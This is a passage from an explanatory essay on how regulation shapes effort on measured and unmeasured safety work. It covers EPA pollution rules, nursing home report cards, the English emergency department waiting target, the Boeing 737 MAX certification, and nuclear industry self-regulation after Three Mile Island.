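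Gibson's results for metals, a group that includes steel, leave some doubt. Water emissions rose by 219 percent, but air emissions fell by only 4 percent and releases onto land fell by 78 percent, which does not look like pollution moving from air to water. Gibson warns that the results for single industries are based on few regulated plants. He also cites two studies, of chlorinated solvents and of chemical manufacturers, that found no shift caused by the Clean Air Act. The increase in water pollution is probably real, but the evidence for it comes largely from one study, and the size of the increase is uncertain.

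### Self-reported pounds and actual harm

Companies write the inventory's reports themselves, usually from engineering models rather than measurements. They face fines for false reports but not for high emissions, so they have less reason to cheat. A consistent error in a plant's reports would also matter little, because Gibson compared each plant with itself. A bigger problem would arise if regulation changed how a plant reports. A company that installs a scrubber may study its waste water closely for the first time, and its reported emissions could then rise by more than its real ones.

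Pounds are also a poor measure of harm, since some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. When Gibson weighted releases by toxicity, the estimated increase in water pollution was larger but much less precise. He preferred the unweighted figures, partly because a chemical's toxicity weight can differ a thousandfold between methods.

Counting pounds probably overstates the damage from leakage between plants. The extra emissions occurred in counties with cleaner air and, on average, a third as many people. If harm were proportional to county population, a 57 percent offset in pounds would be a 19 percent offset in harm. No similar estimate is possible for releases to water, because researchers know much less about their health effects.

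### Regulating air and water together

One remedy is to widen the rule. The EPA did this late for power plants, with a 2015 waste water rule that targeted the waste from air-cleaning equipment. It had tried to cover both air and water pollution from the start in its 1998 Cluster Rule for pulp and paper mills, its first regulation to combine standards for the two.

The Cluster Rule grew out of concern about dioxin, a highly toxic chemical. Many mills bleached pulp with chlorine, which produced chloroform and traces of dioxin. Environmental groups sued the EPA in 1985, and the agency agreed in 1988 to investigate and regulate. It proposed a rule in 1993 and issued a less demanding one in 1998. The air standards took effect in 2001, and the water standards applied to each mill when it renewed its permit.

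Writing the standards together let the EPA plan for changes to the production process, not just for filters and treatment tanks. A mill can remove more of the lignin, a component of wood, before bleaching and so use less chlorine. It then makes less chloroform and dioxin, and so releases less into air, water or land. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this makes reducing air pollution and reducing water pollution complementary tasks.

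*Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance* (Gray and Shadbegian 2015) compares the EPA's forecasts with what happened at about 150 mills between 1991 and 2009. Of about 490 mills in the country, 155 had to meet the new air standards, and 96 of those also had to meet the water standards. The paper compares changes at these two groups with those at pulp mills that the rule did not cover.

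| Pollutant | Reduction the EPA expected | Mills under air and water standards | Mills under air standards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloroform | 99% | 99% in air, 96% in water | Smaller reductions |
| Toxic air pollutants | 59% | 17–30% | No clear change |
| Volatile organic compounds | 49% | 36–58% | 15–52% |
| Particulates | 37% | No clear change | No clear change |

The lower figures in these ranges come from comparing each mill with itself over time, and the higher ones from comparing different mills after adjusting for size, age and other characteristics.

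Chloroform fell almost exactly as the EPA had predicted, in both air and water, so mills did not reduce it in one by releasing more into the other. The EPA had also expected particulates to fall as a side effect, but they did not. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (Fraas and Egorenkov, 2018) also found that toxic air emissions from pulp and paper mills fell by less than the EPA had projected. Widening a rule seems to work best when one change removes several hazards at their source. Adding unrelated requirements might just increase competition for the same money.

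Results for the mills that faced only the air standards may indicate what a narrower rule would have done. When Gray and Shadbegian compared each mill with itself over time, total toxic releases at these mills rose relative to the uncovered mills, while toxic air emissions showed no clear change. Mills under both standards did better on every measure of toxic releases. These results fit the idea that an air-only rule lets pollution move elsewhere, but the increase did not appear with the other statistical method. The air-only mills also differed from the mills under both standards from the start, because the water standards applied only to mills that bleached with chlorine.

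Regulating air and water together does not seem to have been prohibitively expensive. According to a study that Fraas and Egorenkov quote, the EPA had overestimated the capital cost by 30 to 100 percent, partly because mills had flexibility in how they complied and partly because some mills closed. Nobody knows what separate air and water rules would have cost.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement the Cluster Rule caused. Chloroform releases fell throughout the 1990s, before the standards took effect, and the 99 percent includes those earlier cuts. Dioxin discharges into water fell by 55 grams a year between 1992 and 1995, from 70 to 15, while the EPA expected the rule itself to cut only 11. Some mills may have acted early because they knew a rule was coming. Others were already under pressure from state limits and bad publicity, and Gray and Shadbegian suggest that the rule's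 direct effect may have been mostly to make the lagging mills clean up.

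## Nursing home report cards: care that was reported and care that was not

Disclosure rules only require a company to publish figures about itself and let the public decide what to do about them, whereas clean air rules order a factory to pollute less. A company can legally publish a bad score, so disclosure sets no minimum for it to fall back to. But the choice of figures may still lead companies to put less effort into whatever stays unpublished. Some AI transparency laws rely on disclosure, and American nursing homes have been subject to it for more than twenty years.

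Nursing homes in the US must also meet minimum standards, which inspectors check about once a year. The inspections cover roughly 190 items, and families found the results hard to compare. In April 2002 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the homes, began publishing ten simpler measures for most homes in six pilot states. It extended this programme, the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, nationwide that November.

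Separate measures gave the percentage of residents who needed more help with daily activities than before, who spent most of their time in bed or a chair, who had lost control of their bowels or bladder, who had become more depressed or anxious, and whom staff physically restrained. Three measures covered patients recovering after a hospital stay.

### What inspectors found after the scores came out

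In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (2012), the economist Susan Feng Lu used the initiative to test Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of measured and unmeasured tasks. Quality improved on the published measures and deteriorated on unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so they had apparently shifted effort from the unpublished measures to the published ones. Demand also began to follow the published scores.

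A companion paper by Lu, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, gives detailed figures for 5,434 homes inspected between January and September 2002. In the pilot states, some homes happened to be inspected before the scores came out and others afterwards. Lu compared the two groups and allowed for the change over the same months in states without published scores. Inspectors issue a citation for each item on which a home falls below the minimum standard, so more citations mean worse care.

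| Measure | Change in pilot states | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Published: mostly in bed or a chair | −0.97 percentage points | Borderline |
| Published: lost bowel or bladder control | −1.04 points | Yes |
| Published: needed more help with daily activities | −0.14 points | No |
| Published: less able to move around | −0.89 points | No |
| Published: more depressed or anxious | −2.29 points | No |
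| Unpublished clinical care | −0.01 citations per inspection | No |
| Unpublished quality of life and administration | +1.03 citations | Yes |
| All citations | +1.24 citations | Yes |

The average home had 6.7 citations, so an extra 1.24 is a rise of nearly a fifth. Most of the increase came from quality of life, which includes dignity, activities and housekeeping, and from administration, which includes privacy, complaints and protection from abuse.

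Lu suggests that unpublished clinical care held steady because it overlapped with the care that the published measures covered. For example, a nurse who helps a resident out of bed to improve a score may also notice that the resident is not eating. The activities programme does not benefit in this way because it needs separate staff time.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. In the raw figures, citations at for-profit homes rose by 0.14 in the pilot states and fell by 0.27 elsewhere. That gap of about 0.4 is a third of the 1.24, and the rest comes from statistical adjustments. Most of the raw gap reflects improvement elsewhere rather than worse care in the pilot states. With only six pilot states, the margins of error are probably too narrow.

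Nonprofit homes seemed to respond much as for-profit ones did, although they have no owners who receive profits. Their costs did not change noticeably, which fits the idea that they shifted effort within a fixed budget. But the nonprofit results are shaky because Lu's estimates conflict. In a separate analysis of nonprofits, citations increased more at homes that relied more on donations. The same equation implies that citations fell at a nonprofit with the average share of donations, whereas the main estimate shows an increase.

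### Returns to hospital, and drugs in place of restraints

*Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care* (Werner, Konetzka and colleagues, 2009) studied people who enter a nursing home to recover after a hospital stay. It used small homes, which did not have to publish scores, as a comparison group. Two of the three published measures improved once reporting began. The researchers also tracked how often patients went back to hospital within 30 days for a problem that better care might have prevented. CMS did not publish that rate, and it did not improve significantly and in some cases got worse.

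Lu found that unpublished care deteriorated overall, while Werner and her colleagues mostly found no change. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a preventable return to hospital is a failure of clinical care, and Lu also found no change in unpublished clinical care. The deterioration she found was in areas such as dignity and activities, which would not show up in hospital admissions.

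The disagreement with *Does Information Matter?* is harder to explain. This study also used the staggered start across states, but found that the initiative was generally unrelated to quality or demand. Homes with more competitors did improve more than homes with fewer. Any such comparison depends on the seven months when only the pilot states had published scores, a short time for homes to change their care or for families to change their choices.

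The clearest example of substitution involves physical restraints and antipsychotic drugs, which can also subdue people. McKnight's, a trade publication, reports on research that again used small exempt homes for comparison. Among residents with severe cognitive impairment, physical restraint use fell by 8.3 percentage points at homes that had to publish the figure and by 3.3 at exempt homes. Antipsychotic use among these residents rose by 4.5 points at reporting homes and 2.9 at exempt ones. The researchers attributed about 36 percent of the rise at reporting homes to the report cards, which matches the 1.6-point difference between the two groups. In 2005 the Food and Drug Administration issued its strongest type of warning about giving these drugs to people with dementia.

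In 2012, CMS also began publishing antipsychotic use, as part of a campaign that included closer inspection. Crystal, Jarrín and colleagues (2020) report in *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes Campaign* that use fell from 23.9 percent of residents in 2011 to 14.3 percent by mid-2019. Adding the measure to the report card may have helped, but the closer inspections make it hard to know how much. The homes also supplied many of the figures themselves.

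### Homes that grade themselves

*Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* (Chen and Grabowski, 2023) compared what homes reported in 2018 and 2019 with Medicare's records of prescriptions and diagnoses. Homes reported 88 percent of the antipsychotic use that appeared in the prescription records. The published measure of antipsychotic use leaves out residents with schizophrenia, because the drugs are an accepted treatment for it. Only 55 percent of the schizophrenia diagnoses that homes reported also appeared in Medicare's records. Incomplete records could explain some of the mismatch, but some homes may have kept prescribing the drugs and changed the diagnosis. Chen and Grabowski also cite earlier research in which homes reported only 58 percent of falls and 60 percent of pressure ulcers.

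These gaps cast doubt on some of the earlier improvements. Werner and her colleagues found improvement in scores that came from the homes' own assessments, but not in the rate that came from Medicare's records of hospital stays.

Lu's figures contain a similar hint. Subtracting the changes in unpublished items from the change in total citations leaves a rise of about 0.2 citations on the published subjects. Inspectors may therefore have found slightly more faults in the areas where the homes' scores were improving, although the margin of error on the 0.2 figure is unknown.

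Staffing figures were also unreliable, because homes reported their own staffing for a short period around the annual inspection. In 2017 CMS began to collect daily payroll records instead. McKnight's describes an analysis by Kaiser Health News in which seven in ten homes had fewer staff than they had reported, and staffing was 12 percent lower on average. According to KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked*, staff at an average home cared for nearly twice as many residents on the worst-staffed days as on the best.

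Misreporting accounts for only part of the gap. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), Grabowski says that staffing really was unusually high around the time of an inspection. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that homes brought in more and better staff for the inspection, admitted fewer people and temporarily discharged others, and that nearly all of these changes disappeared as soon as it was over. An auditor could have confirmed every number from that week and still misjudged care over the year. Even so, the inspection ratings helped distinguish better homes from worse ones.

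Payroll records made such temporary improvements easier to see. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) found that homes had about 17 percent less staffing at weekends than on weekdays, and 38 percent less registered nurse staffing. But *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (2026) finds that the official turnover measures now miss a growing short-term workforce.

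### A four-hour limit in English emergency departments

A narrow measure can still do a lot of good. From 2004 the English health service required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98 percent (later 95 percent) of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* explains that managers who missed the target risked losing their jobs. This was much stronger pressure than publication alone, and the target measured only speed, not the quality of treatment.

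Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated the effect of the four-hour target by comparing actual waiting times, which bunched around the limit, with the smoother pattern expected without a target. The policy shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. It also led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them to hospital, and mortality fell by 14 percent.

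Mortality fell most among the groups of patients whose waits fell most, not among those with the largest increase in admissions. In their summary for VoxEU, Gruber and his colleagues call this strong evidence that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives, though not proof of cause. A later study of more than 5 million patients in England also linked longer waits to more deaths. It found one extra death for every 82 people who waited six to eight hours for admission, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

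So the target probably worked because long waits are themselves dangerous. Hospitals could distort other decisions to meet it and still save lives, as long as they really moved patients sooner. But the mortality estimate covers only emergency patients, and the extra admissions may have taken beds or staff from patients elsewhere in the hospital.

### When publication helps the care it leaves out

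Publishing scores does not reliably improve even the care they cover. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care* (2018) cites a randomised trial in which releasing hospitals' scores did not significantly improve care for heart attacks or heart failure. In *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes* (2026), hospitals that published their stroke results met every applicable standard of care for 95.2 percent of patients, compared with 92.3 percent at hospitals that did not. This difference may exist because better hospitals are more willing to publish.

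Publishing a measure seems most likely to improve unpublished care when both depend on the same staff and routines. Lu's clinical results are the closest example, and the benefit there was only enough to prevent a decline. Publication draws effort away when published and unpublished care compete for the same staff hours, or when an unpublished practice can replace a published one, as drugs replaced restraints.

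Competition probably increases both effects. A good score is worth more where families have other homes to choose from, so a home has more reason to improve its score and to neglect care that the score does not measure. Homes can respond to ratings even without much of a market, though. *Quality Improvement Efforts in VA Community Living Centers Increased Following Public Reporting* (Davila, Mills and colleagues, 2021) examines the 134 nursing homes that the Department of Veterans Affairs runs for US military veterans. The homes' efforts to improve increased after the department began publishing ratings in 2018, although more effort does not guarantee better care.

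The choice of measure also matters. The rate of preventable returns to hospital depends on many kinds of care, and nursing homes don't record it themselves. To improve the rate, a home would have to attend to kinds of care that no report card lists.

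## The Boeing 737 MAX: rivalry under a shared certification standard

Nursing homes supply many of the figures the public uses to judge them. Aircraft manufacturers have even more influence over their own oversight, because some of their employees approve designs on the government's behalf. Before airlines can fly a new model in the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that it meets detailed safety rules. Boeing and its European rival Airbus must both satisfy the FAA, so neither can gain by openly ignoring the rules. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and by March 2019 two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people.

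The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it reads as a one-sided case against Boeing, but much of its evidence comes from the company's own emails and test records.

### New engines and a promise about training

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing plane with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. A month later the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees that he doubted Boeing would put new engines on its 737, and that it should probably build a new plane instead. But in the spring of 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. By August Boeing had launched a 737 with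 new engines. An industry analyst estimated that updating the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

Airlines could also train pilots for the re-engined plane cheaply. The FAA decides how much training pilots need when they move from one version of a plane to the next. Boeing made it a design objective that 737 pilots could switch to the MAX after at most 16 hours of computer lessons, with no time in a flight simulator.

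In its contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX, Boeing agreed to cut the price of each plane by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest Airlines' *Supplemental Agreement No. 20* (2023) dates the original purchase agreement to 13 December 2011, six weeks before Boeing applied to the FAA to certify the plane. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest had used all its options.

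The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have taken about 7 or 8 percent of that. The larger loss would probably have come from other airlines, which would have had less reason to prefer the MAX to the Airbus.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground, so the larger engines did not fit in the old position. Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose more likely to rise when the plane was flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too high, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. In one test manoeuvre, the pilot's control column also offered too little resistance to meet FAA rules. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software called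 the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

MCAS took its angle-of-attack reading from a sensor on the side of the plane's nose. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could counter this with switches on the control column, but if the reading was still too high a few seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

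Every MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. The FAA (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the changes needed before the plane could fly again.

Boeing could rely on one sensor because it had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure. Engineers rate each possible failure by its likely effects, and the rating determines how much protection the plane needs. Broadly, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "catastrophic" failure must be rarer than once in a billion hours and no single fault may cause it. Boeing chose the major rating because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

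Boeing had evidence against this assumption from the start. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to respond to such a failure within four seconds. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten, and described the result as catastrophic. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at low speeds and move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis afterwards.

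The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told the committee that he had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activations or the ten-second test. So at least some of Boeing's managers approved a system they did not understand, and the managers do not seem to have knowingly accepted the full danger.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX left Denpasar in Indonesia with a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots struggled to control the plane. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told them to switch off electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention that they had switched off the power.

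A new crew took off in the same plane the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and 13 minutes into the flight the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Both pilots had thousands of hours on 737s, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual.

In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the MAX fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX shortly after it took off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after several other countries had done so.

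### What certification covered

Boeing applied to certify the MAX as a changed version of the 737, not as a new plane, and listed 201 significant changes. The FAA's rule for changed products requires the changed parts to meet current standards, but a manufacturer can ask for an exception where compliance would be impractical.

Boeing also asked the FAA for an exception from a rule on crew alerts. Most newly certified airliners since 1982 have had a system that shows pilots what faults the plane has and which to deal with first. In an internal presentation, Boeing staff argued that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and planned how to present their "cost story" to the FAA. The FAA granted the exception. Some experts think such a system could have reduced the pilots' confusion in both 737 MAX crashes.

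After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the process for changed products. But the process did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes would work together or affect the crew.

The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work. In 2013 it assigned 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had assigned Boeing 79 of 91. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives carried out these tasks on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

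Aviation regulators normally delegate some certification tasks to manufacturers, who know their own systems best, but this works badly when the regulator cannot tell which tasks to keep. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that a review panel found the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The panel also found that too few FAA specialists worked on the project, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

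The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure presents the MAX as a model that complied with the rules but had two crashes. It cites a draft FAA review from February 2019, which found that the certification of MCAS broke no rules. The FAA never finished that review, and at least one feature of the MAX did break the rules. Boeing's approved design included an alert for when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX planes. Boeing found out in August 2017, planned to fix the alert in 2020, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

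It is also unclear how much a full certification would have helped. A committee set up by the US Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts, who all said that certifying the MAX as a new plane would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new plane would have needed modern crew alerts.

### Lawful cuts and concealment

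Boeing's conduct ranged from decisions that the FAA had approved to deception that led to a criminal charge.

| What Boeing did | Was it within the rules? |
|---|---|
| Left out a modern crew-alerting system | Yes, the FAA granted an exception |
| Rejected a backup airspeed indicator because of cost and the risk of simulator training | Apparently |
| Cut 2,000 hours of electronics testing to save money | Apparently |
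| Kept the ten-second test result from the FAA | Yes, no rule required Boeing to share it |
| Described MCAS externally as part of an older system | Unclear; technically accurate, but meant to limit scrutiny |
| Delivered about 200 planes with a sensor alert that did not work | No, the approved design included the alert |
| Misled FAA training officials about when MCAS could activate | No, and it led to a criminal charge |

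The first three are lawful cuts to safety measures that the rules did not cover. The ten-second result is harder to classify, because Boeing concealed something important without breaking a disclosure rule. At least four authorised representatives knew about the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. An AI law that lists what developers must report would likewise let them withhold any test result not on the list.

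Boeing's description of MCAS falls between lawfully cutting safety measures and deception. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. Boeing points out that it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and sometimes called it new. The Joint Authorities panel agreed that the FAA was not completely unaware of MCAS, but found that information about it had reached separate groups in fragments.

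In a narrower criminal case, the US Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned around November 2016 that MCAS could activate at low speeds, and had then misled the FAA officials who decided on training. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022. Boeing later agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal, and in November 2025 he dismissed the case at the government's request.

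Most of the dangerous design decisions came before that deception. Boeing had already chosen the single sensor and expanded MCAS without a new failure analysis, and the FAA had provisionally approved computer-only training in August 2016. But the FAA officials who agreed in March 2016 to remove MCAS from the flight manual did not know that Boeing had approved the more powerful version hours earlier. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated that approval with the removal of MCAS from the manual.

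Better information might have prevented the first crash, since the pilots on the previous day's flight survived after someone told them which switches to use. But information alone was probably not enough, because the Ethiopian crash happened four months after Boeing had described MCAS to its airline customers. The design was unsafe even without the deception, which made it more dangerous.

### What competition explains

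Competition from Airbus influenced Boeing's decision to re-engine the 737, the schedule and the training goal. Boeing managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. But Airbus faced the same market and its re-engined plane had no comparable crashes, so rivalry cannot fully explain the crashes of the MAX. Boeing was trying to catch up and had an older design that was harder to adapt. In the race experiment described earlier, players who were behind also chose the unsafe option more readily.

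The evidence for substitution in the strict sense is weak. The committee's account does not show Boeing cutting safety measures outside certification to pay for the ones that certification required. The company was not short of money. It spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, several times the estimated cost of developing a new plane. Time was scarcer, because airlines were ready to order from Airbus.

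The training rule made visible changes to the cockpit expensive, including changes that would have made the plane safer. Boeing rejected the backup airspeed indicator partly for this reason, and it had the same reason to keep MCAS out of the manual. The rule protected pilots only if the FAA learned about every change that mattered, but it gave Boeing a reason to understate them.

### The 2020 reforms and the door plug

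The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who work on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with them. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating decisions on critical design features. Under these rules, Boeing would probably have had to disclose the ten-second test.

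Congress was less firm about crew alerts. The law barred the FAA from certifying planes without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Two versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline, so Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets. Nobody recorded this, so no inspector checked the bolts afterwards. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers, and criticised the FAA's oversight.

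Unlike the MCAS failure, the door plug accident involved poor compliance, because Boeing's procedures already required a record of the work. The 2020 law dealt mainly with the approval of designs. It also ordered the FAA to make manufacturers adopt company-wide systems for finding and managing safety risks, but the FAA did not issue that rule until April 2024, after the accident. The accident therefore shows that the reforms had not fixed production quality by early 2024, but it is not a fair test of the whole law.

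Boeing and the FAA had received earlier warnings about production. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million and improve its quality controls to settle a series of FAA investigations. In June 2018 a senior supervisor at the Renton factory warned that schedule pressure was harming quality and said he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane, but Boeing continued to increase production.

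After the door plug failure, the FAA capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 planes a month until it was satisfied with the company's quality controls. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, which suggests it saw some improvement. The cap reduced the pressure to build faster without requiring inspectors to check every bolt. But it applied only to Boeing, so Airbus remained free to expand. A common rule on production speed would have held back both companies.

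## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: an industry that went beyond its rules

Boeing was competing with Airbus for orders when it designed the 737 MAX. Most American companies that ran nuclear power plants in the 1970s were local monopolies, yet many of them also treated the regulator's minimum as enough. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up a private organisation to inspect each other's plants against a higher standard.

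### The Kemeny Commission on rules and safety

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted, but nobody died. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by the mathematician John Kemeny.

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, concentrated at the time on parts labelled "safety-related". The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) explains that a part without this label did not need a licensing review or a backup, and that NRC inspectors ordinarily ignored it. The plant's owner initially decided which parts to label, subject to NRC approval. The valve that stuck open was not labelled because a second valve behind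 it could close the same pipe, and the second valve was not labelled because the first was in front of it.

The commission concluded that these categories had led companies to do only what the rules required and to equate compliance with safety. For example, according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the commission found that the plant's training programme met NRC standards, but that the standards were "shallow" and had not prepared operators for the accident.

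The commission thought the number of rules made this worse. In its chapter on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), it said that a vast body of regulations tends to focus a company's attention narrowly on complying with them, and it warned that rules as voluminous and complex as the NRC's could reduce safety. Companies in this position treat compliance as a ceiling. There is some substitution too, because attention is limited, like money, and meeting the rules can take it away from other safety work. However, the evidence came mainly from one accident, and the commission said its criticism of the industry held only if the companies it had examined were typical.

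The Kemeny Commission wanted strict government standards, and it also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

### How INPO inspects a plant

The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the US has belonged to it since. INPO describes its own methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), and the account is correspondingly favourable.

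INPO evaluates each plant about every two years, alternating between a full review and a smaller visit. A full review usually takes a team of 18 to 25 people, some of whom work at other companies' plants. INPO expected to borrow about 650 of these outside workers in 2025, in addition to its own staff of about 375. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies and examines maintenance, training, fire protection and managers' conduct. It compares what it finds with standards that INPO and the industry wrote together, which often go beyond federal rules.

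At the end of the review, the team gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the company's chief executive. It often includes impressions that it can't yet support with data, so the company can deal with problems before performance suffers. A government inspector would struggle to require changes based on an impression. An experienced operator from another plant can notice a badly run shift even if the crew has broken no rule, so peer review can cover some safety measures that regulations don't.

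Companies face several kinds of pressure to act on INPO's findings. In a closed session at an annual conference, INPO shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. INPO also sends its evaluations to the industry's mutual insurer, and the results affect each company's premiums. If a company doesn't respond, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership.

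INPO turns to the NRC as a last resort. If it learns that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), say that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

INPO keeps its reports confidential, arguing that plant staff will speak frankly only if nobody uses their words against them. This is almost the opposite of the nursing home report cards, which are public. A plant's owner can't advertise a good score, which removes one reason to manipulate it, although insurance costs and the chief executive's pride are still reasons. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scores are accurate.

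### Why owners cared about each other's plants

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews, gave the best-known explanation of why companies accepted all this. Its title refers to the belief among nuclear executives that an accident at any plant would threaten all of them. They had seen this happen after Three Mile Island, when the NRC issued no new operating licences to anyone for almost a year. Federal law also requires every reactor's owner to contribute to compensation if claims from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance.

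A well-run company therefore had a selfish reason to improve the worst-run one. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission saw oil companies as also dependent on their industry's lowest performers. But the commission expected the model to be harder to copy there than in nuclear power, where only 26 companies owned plants, at 66 sites.

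### Fewer shutdowns, and who deserves the credit

Reactors shut down automatically when their instruments detect a problem. Engineers call this a scram. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) explain in *Learning by Accident?* that unplanned scrams put extreme stress on equipment and so raise the risk of a serious accident.

Scrams became much rarer after Three Mile Island. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) reports an industry estimate that unplanned automatic scrams fell by almost 90 percent between 1980 and 1995. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* (2009) shows a similar improvement since 1985.

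| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams, all US reactors | Over 500 in 1985 | About 50 in 2007 |
| Significant safety events per reactor | Almost 2.5 in 1985 | 0.1 in 2007 |
| Workers' total radiation dose | 100% (1985 level) | Under 20% in 2007 |
| Median capability factor | 82.6% in 1995, then a record | Above 93% in 2024 |

A plant's capability factor is the share of its maximum output that it was able to produce, not counting limits beyond its managers' control. Progress has not been entirely steady, as scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. Still, the American Nuclear Society's *Power & Operations* (2026) reports that 90 of 95 reactors were in the NRC's top performance category for 2025.

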